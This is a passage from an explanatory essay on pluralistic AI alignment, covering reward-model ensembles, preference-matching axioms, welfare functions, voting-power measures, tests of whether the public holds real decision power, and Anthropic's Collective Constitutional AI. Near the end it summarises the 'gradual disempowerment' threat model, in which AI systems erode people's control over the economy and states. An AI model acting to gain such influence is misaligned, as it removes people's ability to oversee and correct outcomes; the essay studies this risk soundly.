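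Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response B to response A on basic income, and 70% prefer B on rent control. A single reward model that ranks B higher both times, as the majority does, is off by 0.4 and 0.3, an average squared error of 0.125. Two reward models, one with a weight of 0.6 that always ranks B higher and one with a weight of 0.4 that always ranks A higher, match the first percentage and are off by 0.1 on the second, which cuts the error to 0.005. Three can match both percentages exactly. One with a weight of 0.6 ranks B higher both times, one with a weight of 0.1 ranks B higher only on rent control, and one with a weight of 0.3 always ranks A higher.

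The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward model and, for each conversation, draws one of these language models at random according to the weights. On basic income, users get B 60% of the time and A 40%. Hard optimisation nearly erases a minority view when there is only one reward model, but not here, because the language model that prefers A is still drawn for 40% of conversations however hard the developer trains it.

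The method needs several labels for each comparison, but no information about who gave them. The first reward model learns to predict how annotators split on each comparison. Each later model trains on the existing set's remaining errors, and the developer readjusts the weights after each addition. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt. But Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for a given average error doesn't depend on how many annotators there are.

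They trained sets of up to eight reward models on four datasets. Two to four were often enough to beat the best possible score for a single reward model that always sides with one response, and the gains tapered off at around six. That baseline is rather easy to beat, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also express a 60–40 split as a probability. Instead of training a separate language model on each reward model, they checked that the reward models ranked sampled responses differently.

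Calibration only covers pairwise comparisons. In the example of the three people with different first choices, two reward models can match the group's split on every pair. One ranks the options A, B, C and has a weight of 2/3, and the other ranks them C, B, A and has a weight of 1/3. A chatbot built on these two models would never choose B, although it was one person's first choice. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it would require full rankings or questions about the best of several responses.

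They also prove that a developer can drop outliers with a limited loss of calibration. Outliers are reward models that disagree with annotators far more often than the best single model does. But a model that represents a minority can look like an outlier. If 90% of people prefer B to A on every question, a reward model that matches the other 10% disagrees with a random annotator nine times as often as the majority's model does. A developer who drops every model whose disagreement rate is more than three times the lowest would leave that minority unrepresented.

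### Axioms for matching preferences

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, state the aim of matching as axioms for the policy itself. The first, preference matching, requires the rule to return probabilities whose ratios reproduce every pairwise split, whenever such probabilities exist. If three people prefer B and two prefer A, the model does B 60% of the time. With three options, suppose A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one. A matching distribution then exists only if A beats C by four to one, and it gives A, B and C probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The majority cycle among the 23 people has no matching distribution, so the axiom does not apply to it.

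Such a distribution exists exactly when the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences. RLHF then produces it if the developer converts the fitted scores directly into probabilities, with β = 1 and a starting model that favors no option. RLHF also satisfies preference equivalence, which requires equal probabilities for options in symmetrical positions, such as one third for each of three options in a perfectly balanced cycle.

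The third axiom, group preference matching, is meant for the remaining cases. It divides people into groups whose preferences each fit the Bradley–Terry model, finds the matching distribution for each group, and averages these distributions, weighted by group size. If each person forms their own group, the result is the distribution of first choices, which is random dictatorship. Xiao and colleagues state that every valid division gives the same answer, but this seems to need a stricter condition on the groups. For example, if one person ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, they split evenly on every pair. Treating them as one group gives each option a probability of one third, while treating them as two groups gives A and C one half each and B zero.

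RLHF fails this third axiom. A developer who wants to satisfy it has to give up majority rule, since even a clear Condorcet winner gets only its share, and has to spend more on data. Developers usually collect one label per comparison, which looks like a 100–0 split whatever people think, and Xiao and colleagues say that their modified training would need many more labelers. Their shortcut for estimating the target is to count first choices, which developers have to ask people for.

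For developers who prefer majority rule, the same paper recommends training only on majority verdicts, which amounts to Copeland's rule. This turns a 60–40 split into 100–0 before training starts, so developers have to choose between proportional representation and majority rule when they prepare the data.

### Juries and welfare functions

The literature on pluralism also covers aggregation. Besides their three kinds of pluralistic model, Sorensen and colleagues define a jury-pluralistic benchmark, which estimates how much each member of a chosen jury values a response and combines these values into one score using a welfare function. The jury can mirror a country's population or deliberately give more influence to some groups, such as people who face harassment in an online community.

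One family of welfare functions has a single setting, ρ, for how much inequality matters. For n jurors with positive values j₁ to jₙ,

W = ((1/n) × Σ jᵢ^(1−ρ))^(1/(1−ρ))

At ρ = 0, the formula gives the average of the values. At ρ = 1, it needs a separate definition, which is the nth root of the product of the values. As ρ grows without limit, the result approaches the value of the worst-off juror. The previous section's two responses, one worth 2 to everyone and the other worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, score as follows.

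| Setting | Worth 2 to everyone | Worth 3 to half, 1 to half |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (average) | 2 | 2 |
| ρ = 1 (product) | 2 | 1.73 |
| ρ = 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| ρ without limit (worst-off) | 2 | 1 |

Under the product, the second response ties with the first if the half of the jurors who gain from it value it at 4 instead of 3. At ρ = 2, no gain to them is large enough to make up for the other half's loss. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest counting the jurors whose value exceeds a threshold, which favours the first response at a threshold of 1.5 and the second at 2.5.

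The benchmark has the faults of whichever function it uses. Adding up values lets a few fanatics with extreme values dominate, and majoritarian functions allow a tyranny of the majority. People may also mean different things by the same number. Multiplying values partly avoids that problem, because doubling all of one juror's values doesn't change which response wins, but the result still depends on what each juror counts as zero.

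A jury benchmark scores one response at a time, so training on it favours the single best response and leaves no shares for anyone else. Applying the welfare function to the whole policy can change this. Suppose 60% of people value only B and 40% value only A, each at 1. A policy that does B with probability p gives the first group an expected value of p and the second 1 − p, so the product to maximise is

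p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4

The maximum is at p = 0.6, which is the proportional policy. If a third response were worth 0.8 to everyone, the same rule would always choose it, whereas a random dictatorship never would. In this example, the aggregation rule gives proportional shares when people have nothing in common and a compromise when a good one exists. The rule requires information about how strongly people feel, which a single comparison per person can't provide.

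### Fifty-five per cent

Suppose there are only two behaviours, A and B, and 55% of people prefer B. B is the Condorcet winner, so a rule that always elects Condorcet winners picks B in every conversation, while a proportional rule picks B in 55% of them and A in the rest. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses a two-option case like this to prove that no rule can both be proportional and always elect Condorcet winners.

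The majority rule satisfies more people. If the users resemble the population, 55% of conversations match the user's preference, compared with 50.5% under the proportional rule (0.55² + 0.45²), which sometimes gives A's supporters B and B's supporters A. The majority rule also treats every user alike and doesn't require anyone to trust a lottery.

The case for proportionality is stronger when the same people are outvoted repeatedly. If the 45% are, say, religious users who disagree with the majority on every question about family life, majority rule never gives them the answer they prefer on those questions. Majority rule is also very sensitive to small changes in support near 50%. If support for B falls from 50.5% to 49.5%, perhaps only because of who was sampled, the response changes in every conversation, whereas under a proportional rule it changes in one in a hundred.

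An intermediate κ is a compromise. In the 55–45 case, κ = 10 gives B 77% of conversations and κ = 20 gives it 90%. Neither side gets the guarantee it wanted, and somebody has to choose κ. When a chatbot answers contested questions, a disappointed user can ask again, so losing 4.5 points of satisfaction seems acceptable to avoid shutting out nearly half the public. The case for majority rule is much stronger for a decision that takes effect once, such as deleting the archive.

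### Slates of several answers

A chatbot can sometimes avoid choosing a single answer by giving several at once. Halpern and colleagues suggest querying the language model derived from each reward model in a calibrated set, then either listing the answers or merging them into one consensus statement. A list includes minority views and doesn't leave the answer a user sees to chance. Merging the answers requires aggregation again, because the content of the statement must be selected somehow.

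Choosing a slate is a multi-winner election, and picking the most popular answers is a poor method for it. If the 55% approve of three versions of the same answer, those versions take every place on a slate of three. Social choice theorists have axioms to prevent this. One is justified representation, which applies to any group that makes up at least 1/k of the voters, where k is the number of places, and approves of some answer in common. At least one member of the group must approve of an answer on the slate. This protects the 45% when there are three places and the threshold is a third, but not when there are two and the threshold is 50%. These axioms usually assume that people have approved or ranked the answers, so pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to apply them.

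Listing answers side by side can also suggest that a fringe view has as much support as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues propose showing the support for each answer, though they note that language models were poor at conveying such information. Each user would then see the population's distribution of answers instead of a single answer drawn from it.

Slates work best when people disagree about the content of an answer. On basic income, though, the 23 people disagree about how the chatbot should behave, and a slate of opposing arguments is very close to B. The eight people who wanted the chatbot to take a side would find their favourite answer in the slate, but the chatbot still wouldn't take a side.

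## Testing whether the people consulted hold decision power

A chatbot may leave the conclusion about basic income to its users because the 23 people voted for B, or because its developer had already planned B. Its answers and its score on any measure of agreement with public opinion would be the same in both cases. The answers would differ only if the 23 people had wanted something else.

### Luck and power

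The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished power from luck in a 1980 article, "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?". *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes his definitions. Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try. Your chance of success is the sum of the two. Power goes beyond decisiveness on a single occasion, because it depends on how much opposition an actor can overcome. If the United States tends to want what Mexico wants more often than what Costa Rica wants, Mexico will get its way more often than Costa Rica, but only because it is luckier.

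Suppose a developer has settled on B and nothing will change its mind. Someone who wants B is certain to get it, but only through luck. Someone who wants A has neither luck nor power. If the developer switched its plan to A, the person who wants A would be the lucky one, though neither person would have caused the switch.

*Between Power and Luck* (Selck and Steunenberg, 2004) compared what the European Parliament wanted from EU legislation with what it got. It then used models of the legislative process to separate the Parliament's own power from luck, meaning that other institutions happened to hold similar positions. The study found that the Parliament was rather influential under co-decision, the procedure in which a law needs its approval, but had also benefited from luck.

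Dowding (2003), in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, defends the idea that some people are systematically lucky, meaning that the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. Capitalists are Dowding's main example, since governments facing regular elections have little room to abolish capitalism. An AI company's paying customers are in a similar position, because the company wants their money and will try to please them even if it never holds a vote.

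Lukes and Haglund object that much of this "luck" is really power. Politicians look after business because their chances of re-election depend on how businesses behave, even if no business ever threatens anyone. Dowding tells luck and power apart by looking at what happens when somebody challenges the group's interests, because only a powerful group can respond. By that test, the customers have some power, since they can cancel their subscriptions. Survey respondents whose opinions the developer happens to share have none, because they can do nothing if it stops sharing them.

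### How much one vote can change

Lionel Penrose proposed the first scientific measure of voting power in 1946. He defined a voter's power as the amount by which the voter's "chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half" (quoted in Felsenthal and Machover, *Voting Power Measurement*, 2004). This definition assumes that everyone else votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way.

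Suppose the 23 people hold a majority vote between A and B. Your vote decides the result only if the other 22 split 11 to 11, which happens with probability

C(22, 11) / 2²² = 705,432 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.168

where C(22, 11) is the number of ways to choose 11 people from 22. In these cases you always get your way, and in the rest you get it half the time. Your chance of being on the winning side is therefore 0.168 + 0.832 × ½ = 0.584. That is 0.084 above one half, or half the probability of being decisive. It is only half because a coin toss to break the tie would have given you what you wanted half the time anyway.

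John Banzhaf, a lawyer, reinvented the measure in the 1960s for disputes over weighted voting. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, defines a person's voting power as the fraction of all possible voting combinations in which that person could change the outcome by changing their vote. For one of the 23, that is the full 0.168. Penrose had already switched to this doubled version in 1952. Barry later reinvented the measure too. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Barry dismissed Banzhaf's index as "a mere gimmick" and then, in the same article, proposed a measure that is exactly half of Banzhaf's under Penrose's assumptions.

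Random dictatorship needs a measure of power that allows for chance. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as the probability of an outcome if the voter supports it, minus its probability if the voter opposes it. When the system draws one of 23 ballots at random, switching your ballot changes the outcome's probability by 1/23, or about 0.043, however the others vote.

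Majority voting looks almost four times as good on this measure, but that assumes everyone else votes as if by coin toss. If each person instead has a 60% chance of voting for B, the chance of being decisive under majority rule drops from 0.168 to 0.107. With 1,001 voters, the same change lowers the chance from 2.5% to about one in 29 billion. Under random dictatorship, it is 1 in 1,001 in both cases.

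If opinion is fixed at 60–40, the minority has no chance of getting its choice under majority vote and a 40% chance under random dictatorship. Barry's definition of power helps explain why the two rules differ so much here. In a group of 23, the other 22 people can divide in 23 ways, from 22–0 to 0–22. Your vote matters under majority rule only if they split 11–11, while under random dictatorship it matters a little however they divide.

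Banzhaf defends the even-odds assumption because the measure is meant to judge the voting rules themselves. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state is powerless because of how the neighbours choose to vote, not because of the voting system. This is a good reason to use the measure when nobody yet knows what people think, but it won't satisfy a religious minority when the developer already knows the group will lose every vote on family life.

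### Votes without power

The same calculation can reveal votes that never affect the outcome. Suppose a developer sets up a council in which three organisations have 30 votes each and a group of affected residents has 9, and a decision needs 50 of the 99 votes. Any two organisations have 60 votes and win without the residents, while one organisation and the residents together have only 39 and lose. The residents therefore can't change any decision, even though they hold 9% of the votes.

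Banzhaf describes a case in which New York's highest court considered weighted voting on county boards. The court warned that such plans could leave some small towns unable to affect any decision, and required the boards to support their plans with computer analyses.

The mismatch between voting weight and power tends to shrink when many voters have small weights. Lindner and Machover (2004) study this in *LS Penrose's Limit Theorem*. Penrose's result is that, under certain conditions, the ratio between two voters' powers approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of voters grows. The two ratios can be close even in a small group. If six teachers among the 23 people have two votes each in a majority vote between A and B, and everyone else has one, a teacher is decisive with probability 0.254 and anyone else with probability 0.124, which is close to two to one.

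The total influence people have also depends on the decision rule. If a change needed the consent of all 23 people, each would have only a one in 4.2 million chance of being decisive. A rival index by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik gives each person 1/23 under both unanimity and majority rule, because it treats power as a share of a prize. Felsenthal and Machover argue that this makes little sense for most collective decisions. It also makes little sense for a chatbot's behaviour, because everyone has to live with the result and the winners can't divide it among themselves.

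### When the developer has the last word

Banzhaf calculated a citizen's power in a US presidential election in two steps. A vote can change who wins the state, and the state's electoral votes can change who becomes president. A consultation also has two steps, because a participant's vote can change the result and the result can change the model.

If a developer adopts one in five results, regardless of what they are, each person's influence falls to a fifth, from 0.168 to 0.034 under majority rule and from 0.043 to 0.009 under random dictatorship. If the developer adopts only results that match what it already planned, the results never change its decision and each person's influence is zero. In the following table, the other voters are equally likely to vote either way, and the developer follows its own plan whenever it doesn't adopt a result.

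| Arrangement for the 23 people | Chance of getting your way without voting | Chance if you vote | Effect of switching your vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding majority vote | 50% | 58.4% | 16.8 points |
| Binding random dictatorship | 50% | 52.2% | 4.3 points |
| Majority vote, adopted one time in five | 90% if you share the developer's plan, 10% if you don't | 91.7% or 11.7% | 3.4 points |
| Majority vote, adopted only if it matches the plan | 100% or 0% | 100% or 0% | None |

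People who agree with the developer do best in the last row, where none of the people consulted has any decision power. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to tell who makes the decisions.

Adoption rates aren't much better evidence of decision power. Suppose a developer holds 20 votes and 16 of them go the way it had planned. It carries out its plan every time and announces that it followed the public in 80% of cases. A developer that adopted one result in five, chosen at random, and otherwise kept to the same plan would follow the public in 84% of cases on average. The two can differ only on the four votes that went against the plan. If all 20 had matched the plan, the record could not distinguish a developer bound by the votes from one that never read them. Checking therefore requires knowing what the developer intended before it saw the results, for example from a sealed statement.

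A veto is less drastic. The sociologist James Coleman, whose work Felsenthal and Machover also discuss, separated a voter's power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. The power to prevent action is the chance that the voter could have blocked a change that passed, and the power to initiate it is the chance that the voter could have made a failed change pass.

Suppose the chatbot's behaviour changes only if both the developer and a majority of the 23 people agree, and the developer, like each person, is equally likely to vote for or against. Each person's power to prevent a change is then 0.168, the same as without the veto, but their power to initiate one falls from 0.168 to 0.056. People can therefore still protect what they have, but will find it much harder to get anything new. The developer can prevent every change, and its consent would have been enough to pass a third of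 those that fail.

### An AI system as a function of what people report

Bachmann and colleagues give the question a general form by treating an AI system as a function

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

where X is the input, Pᵢ is what stakeholder i has said about the output they want, and Y is the output. Their example is a chatbot that helps school pupils find a degree. The education authorities want it to mention public and private institutions, parents' associations want scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions would each like the chatbot to promote them. For a given question from a pupil, the function picks one response from many possible ones in light of these wishes, just as a voting rule picks a candidate.

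The developer isn't one of the n stakeholders, because it decides what f is. The voting-power measures above count how often each Pᵢ can change Y, so they compare the stakeholders with one another and leave out the developer. All 23 people could have equal power by these measures, and the developer could still replace f.

In the extreme case, a system uses none of the reports, so f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = f(X). It satisfies anonymity because it ignores everyone's report equally. It also satisfies participation because the reports have no effect, so nobody can get a worse result by submitting one.

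Because no complex AI system will satisfy an axiom every time, Bachmann and colleagues propose measuring how often it does. For participation, a tester would take many inputs and sets of reports, leave out one stakeholder at a time, and record how often that stakeholder did at least as well by taking part. They also suggest comparing the system's output with what it would have produced without any reports, and checking whether a majority, or everyone, prefers the output produced without reports. A system that ignores everyone would get a perfect score on both tests, because its output would be the same with or without the reports.

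These measures detect a system that uses people's reports against them, but not one that ignores those reports. Their measure of how often a system goes against a majority, which relies on sampling alternative outputs, would expose a developer who ignores people and does something unpopular. A developer who ignores people and happens to please them would pass, so the measure captures what Barry calls success.

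### Changing the reports and running the process again

To measure power, a tester has to change what people report and see whether the outcome moves in the direction they asked for. A test with the 23 people and the basic-income question could go like this.

1. Run the whole process with the real reports, including any training, and count how often the model does A, B and C.
2. Change some of the reports, for example by moving several people from B to C, and run everything again with nothing else altered.
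3. Run the process once more with the original reports, to see how much the outcome varies by itself.
4. Compare the change in the outcome with that variation, and with what the announced rule implies.

The repeat run matters because, as Bachmann and colleagues note, a system's outputs can vary widely even if it ignores everybody.

The number of reports a tester needs to change depends on the rule. In a straight vote between B and C, the 23 people prefer B by 13 to 10. If one person switches from B to C, B still wins by 12 to 11, so a tester who changed only one ballot might wrongly conclude that the developer had ignored the ballots. If two switch, C should win. A model that is supposed to produce proportional shares should shift slightly with every ballot. One person who moves from C to B should raise B's share from 39.1% to 43.5%, and detecting this change reliably takes roughly 2,000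 conversations with each version of the model. Differences between training runs would increase the number of runs needed.

The direction of the effect matters as much as its size. Barry defined power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires. If more people ask for B and the model does B less often, their reports have an effect, but it would be odd to call that power. Instant runoff can produce such reversals, so the test could find them even if the developer is honest.

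Retraining a large model for every test would take a lot of compute, though a tester could use a smaller one. Systems that hold a simulated election for each answer take less compute to test, because they take in the reports when they respond. A model trained once to match a survey will fail any test that starts after training, because its probabilities are already fixed.

The hardest part to rerun is the meeting where executives decide whether to go ahead. One could give the executives several sets of results, only one of them real, and have them commit to a response to each before they learn which is real. If they accept only the results that match their plan, the people who voted have no influence, however carefully the engineers count the ballots. Few companies seem likely to volunteer for this, but a sealed record of the plan would provide some of the same evidence with little effort.

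Testing one decision at a time can also miss a group that never gets its way. Bachmann and colleagues discuss fairness over time, where a group that makes up a given percentage of stakeholders should be able to influence at least that percentage of decisions. A group of 40% should be able to influence at least eight of 20 decisions. Under majority rule with a fixed 60–40 split, that group decides none, even though the system always follows the majority.

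### Commitment, veto, revision and appeal

The function f maps reports to an output in a single pass. Much of what gives people power in ordinary politics happens before or after that pass.

As with a voting rule, the developer has to commit to f before the reports come in, but the formula doesn't show whether it has. The formula also assumes that the system exists and is in use. Bachmann and colleagues deal with that separately, under authorisation. People could set binding thresholds in advance, for example on how much bias a system for filtering job applications may have, and the developer could deploy the system only if it meets them, which amounts to a veto. Bachmann and colleagues add that companies often put AI systems to new purposes, so people would need to authorise each use separately. Otherwise a developer could get approval for a homework helper and sell it as an exam marker.

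Opinions also change after the vote. Mushkani wants developers to specify who is responsible for a system after launch, how often someone will audit it, what would trigger a revision and when they would retire it. The people affected by a system have what Mushkani calls "procedural standing" if they can influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about it.

Appeal differs from voting because it helps a person with a particular complaint. If a benefits system wrongly rejects your claim, having had 1/23 of a say in its general principles does little to help you. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected by the software have the least access to correcting it. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a question of governance and depends partly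 on how affected communities can contest or reshape decisions.

### How binding the result is

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) presents the Democracy Levels framework, a scale for how much power an organisation has handed over. The framework draws partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control also passes in steps from driver to car. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people. The last column below applies the scale to a majority vote among the 23.

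| Level | What happens to the rules on persuasion | What one of the 23 votes can do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The developer writes them alone | Nothing, as there is no vote |
| L1 | The developer asks for recommendations when it wants them and interprets them as it likes | Anything from nothing to a good deal, at the developer's discretion |
| L2 | People write the rules, which take effect unless the developer amends or vetoes them through a process or criteria fixed in advance | Decide the result, subject to the veto |
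| L3 | People write the rules and the developer can't veto them, as long as they are feasible and within the agreed topic | Decide the result |
| L4 | A binding vote starts automatically when a stated condition occurs, such as the deployment of a new model | Decide the result, with no way for the developer to avoid holding the vote |
| L5 | People also decide when and how such votes take place, within a system of checks and balances | Decide the result and help to decide the procedure |

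The developer that adopts one result in five and the one that adopts only what it had already planned are both at L1. The scale therefore measures what entitles people to influence, not how much they have. Penrose's and Banzhaf's measures quantify influence but give the same value for a binding vote and an opinion poll with the same counting rule, so a tester needs both the scale and a measure of this kind.

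The wording of a commitment matters a lot at L2 and L3. A developer that may veto only illegal rules has given up much more power than one that may veto anything contrary to its mission. At L3, someone has to judge whether a rule is feasible, and Ovadya and colleagues say that a process fixed in advance should do this. A binding commitment can also expire after a set period, such as two years, or when a model passes some benchmark. One company could be at L2 for decisions about releasing models and at L4 for the document that sets out their behaviour. It could also reach L5 on a minor matter, such as the chatbot's use of emojis, so a high level on one decision does not show that the people consulted have power over important ones.

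Ovadya and colleagues stress that a higher level isn't always better. If the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or a campaign has flooded the vote, L3 binds the developer to a bad decision. They list qualities that a process needs before anyone should give it more power, such as participants who have had a chance to deliberate and a record that outsiders can understand. To be able to keep its promise, the organisation must also commit publicly, fit the process into how it works, and find a technical or legal way to bind itself.

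Neither approach implies a particular level on the scale. Distributional pluralism would be at L3 if people passed a binding rule that the chatbot must match the survey shares. A developer using social-choice aggregation could run an elaborate voting rule on old preference data and remain at L0, having asked no one and promised nothing.

### What representation can do without binding anyone

Supporters of distributional pluralism could reply that decision power is the wrong test, because a model that reflects the range of opinion can inform people and so change their later choices. In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) point out that a matched distribution represents how common each view is. They suggest that systems could also show users which populations and data an answer draws on, or let users choose a population. Someone who learns that most of the country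 shares a complaint they had thought eccentric may write to a politician or join a campaign. Governments also pay attention to opinion polls, even though the results don't bind them.

This is a serious argument, but it doesn't support the kind of matching that Sorensen and colleagues defined. A user who asks once and gets an answer that takes a side on basic income can't tell that 35% of people wanted that behaviour and 65% didn't. The system has to display those percentages to inform anyone. An experimenter could show them to a random half of users and compare what the two halves do afterwards. Even if the halves behaved very differently, people would have power only if their complaints or votes changed what somebody with authority did, so the experimenter would still have to run the test in the previous sections.

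Ratto and colleagues warn that existing inequalities shape the distribution of opinion, so a model that copies this distribution can reproduce those inequalities while appearing neutral. They would weight views by expertise and fairness as well as by how common they are, and they acknowledge that this is a policy choice.

Lukes and Haglund raise a deeper problem: powerful actors can influence what people believe their interests to be. They cite the campaign to repeal the US estate tax, which Republicans often presented as help for small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed. A widely used chatbot could shape opinion in the same way. Its developer might then survey the public, match the results exactly and respond to every change in them. The developer would pass the rerun test, because that test starts from the opinions people report and can't detect who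 shaped them. Voting rules have the same weakness, so rules on persuasion may deserve a binding vote before almost anything else.

### What a published rule can do

Mishra gives the best argument for a published voting rule, which is that it lets outsiders check the developer. If the developer announces that it will use ranked pairs and then publishes the 23 ballots without names, anyone can work out that B should win. If the chatbot then starts taking sides on basic income, everybody will know that the developer broke its word. Outsiders can also check a promise to match published shares, though this takes many more conversations. A developer that has promised nothing can claim that it considered the public's views carefully, whatever the chatbot does.

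Ovadya and colleagues argue that in some critical areas a company may lose less by binding itself to the decisions of the people it consults than by facing the alternatives, which include heavy regulation, a forced break-up and the loss of public trust. A binding process can also settle disputes that would otherwise leave a company unable to act, because any default on a sensitive topic will anger someone.

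The rule is tested only when the developer badly wants to avoid the result. Publication makes a breach visible but doesn't prevent one. Mushkani similarly argues, about documentation of AI systems, that disclosing something doesn't by itself transfer authority over it. Reliably stopping a breach requires somebody other than the developer who has the power to do so, such as a court that can enforce a contract or an outside body whose approval the developer needs to release a model. A sceptic should therefore ask who could sue, whether the developer can amend the rule by itself, and whether it can get round the result by other means. For example, it might train the model to do B as promised, then add an instruction to every conversation that tells the model to take a side.

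If a developer can freely do any of these things, the rule still has some value, because breaking a public promise is embarrassing. But embarrassment works best on companies that care about their reputation, and when people are paying attention, so it would be unwise to rely on it for decisions worth billions.

### Losing influence while keeping the vote

Even if people had binding control over how the major AI models behave, they could still lose control of much else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), as summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), argues that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. The economy, culture and states could each drift away from what people want as AI gradually changes the incentives within them, until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

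This could happen in the economy. Suppose the 23 people work for a company and have a binding vote on how its chatbot behaves. If the company then replaced them with AI agents, the chatbot could still follow their vote exactly and pass every test in this section, but they would have lost their wages and the ability to strike, quit or spend. Something similar could happen with the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to listen to them. One that raised nearly all its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to, even if it held elections on schedule.

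Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them, which excludes what Barry would call luck. They also stress that control exists at different levels, so someone can lose it at one level and keep it at another. For example, a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. A binding vote on model behaviour gives people control at one level, since they can see what the model does, decide what they want and intervene, but they may have no means of intervening at the level of jobs and public revenue.

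Public control of model behaviour answers only part of the argument. It helps most with culture, where what chatbots say is the problem and rules against manipulation could keep people's opinions their own. Voters could also require models to refuse certain kinds of help, for example to officials who want to cancel an election. Such control helps much less with the economy, because an agent that follows every public rule can still take someone's job, and if one developer accepts costly restrictions, its customers can move to a developer that hasn't.

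People would gain more power from votes on whether to use AI for a given purpose at all, which Bachmann and colleagues class as authorisation. Ovadya and colleagues intend their levels to apply to regulators as well as companies, and a regulator can bind all the developers in a market at once. The still broader remedies that Chin and colleagues report from *Gradual Disempowerment* include measuring how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from gaining too much influence and strengthening people's own. The rerun test could help measure lost influence, but only influence over what models do.

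Decision power would still matter if AI made everyone rich. People could then be extremely lucky, getting most of what they want without trying, but only for as long as those who control the systems, or the systems themselves, kept providing it. The less predictable that is, the more valuable power becomes. People's vote over the chatbot would not be a reliable last safeguard, because it binds the developer only while there are courts and regulators willing to enforce it.

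## What happened when AI developers asked the public

Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 each asked about 1,000 people how a chatbot should behave. Both companies published enough about their methods for outsiders to trace much of the process from those answers to a model. Neither promised beforehand to use the result in its products.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In Constitutional AI, a language model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Developers then use these choices in training, much as they would use human comparisons. Anthropic's employees wrote the first constitution for its Claude models. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company acknowledged its "outsized role" in selecting Claude's values and described working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research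 organisation, to see what the public would write instead.

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had been confused and submitted off-topic statements.

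The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, offensive or impossible to act on, which left 275. One removed statement would have had the AI report illegal activity, which a chatbot in 2023 had no means of doing.

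Polis sorts people into opinion groups according to how they voted, and here it found two. Each statement s got a score equal to the product, over the groups g, of the estimated chance that a random member agrees with it:

score(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects the smaller group. Suppose three quarters of the participants are in one group and a quarter in the other. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 86% support overall but scores only 0.57. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. But a minority gets this protection only if the software identifies it as a group. Fifty people who share a religious objection but are scattered through a group of 500 can lower that group's agreement by at most ten percentage points.

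Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length. They published the votes and their code, so anyone can check which statements should have passed.

The team then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between responses. For example, three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle. Merging kept an idea from getting extra weight just because several people had phrased it differently. But Anthropic wasn't sure this was the right choice, since keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better.

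The rule dealt with disagreement by excluding any statement that didn't have enough support in both groups. The constitution therefore left out one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A model still has to respond to questions that depend on that choice, and the vote didn't settle how it should.

### What the public's principles changed

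Anthropic trained two small research models by the same procedure, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's own. This is close to the rerun test in the previous section, except that the researchers swapped the whole constitution instead of varying people's votes.

The two documents shared roughly half their concepts and values. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less stereotyping in all nine social categories of a standard bias test. The difference was especially large for disability, perhaps because the public's constitution emphasized accessibility more. On contentious topics, that model tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer.

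The comparison may understate the effect the public's constitution could have. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, although some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts, and later called this a likely mistake. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

Anthropic also compared both models' answers with Americans' answers to the Pew surveys in OpinionQA. The model trained on the public's principles generally resembled the survey respondents less than the one trained on the company's principles. Participants had voted on how an AI should behave, and many of them wanted it to be impartial. Training a model on an aggregate of the public's preferences about its behavior can therefore move it further from the distribution of public opinion.

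### What reached Claude

Anthropic did not release either research model as Claude. When it released the Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle to their constitution based on the project, which encouraged respect for disability rights. The public had supported that idea, but Anthropic chose which idea to add.

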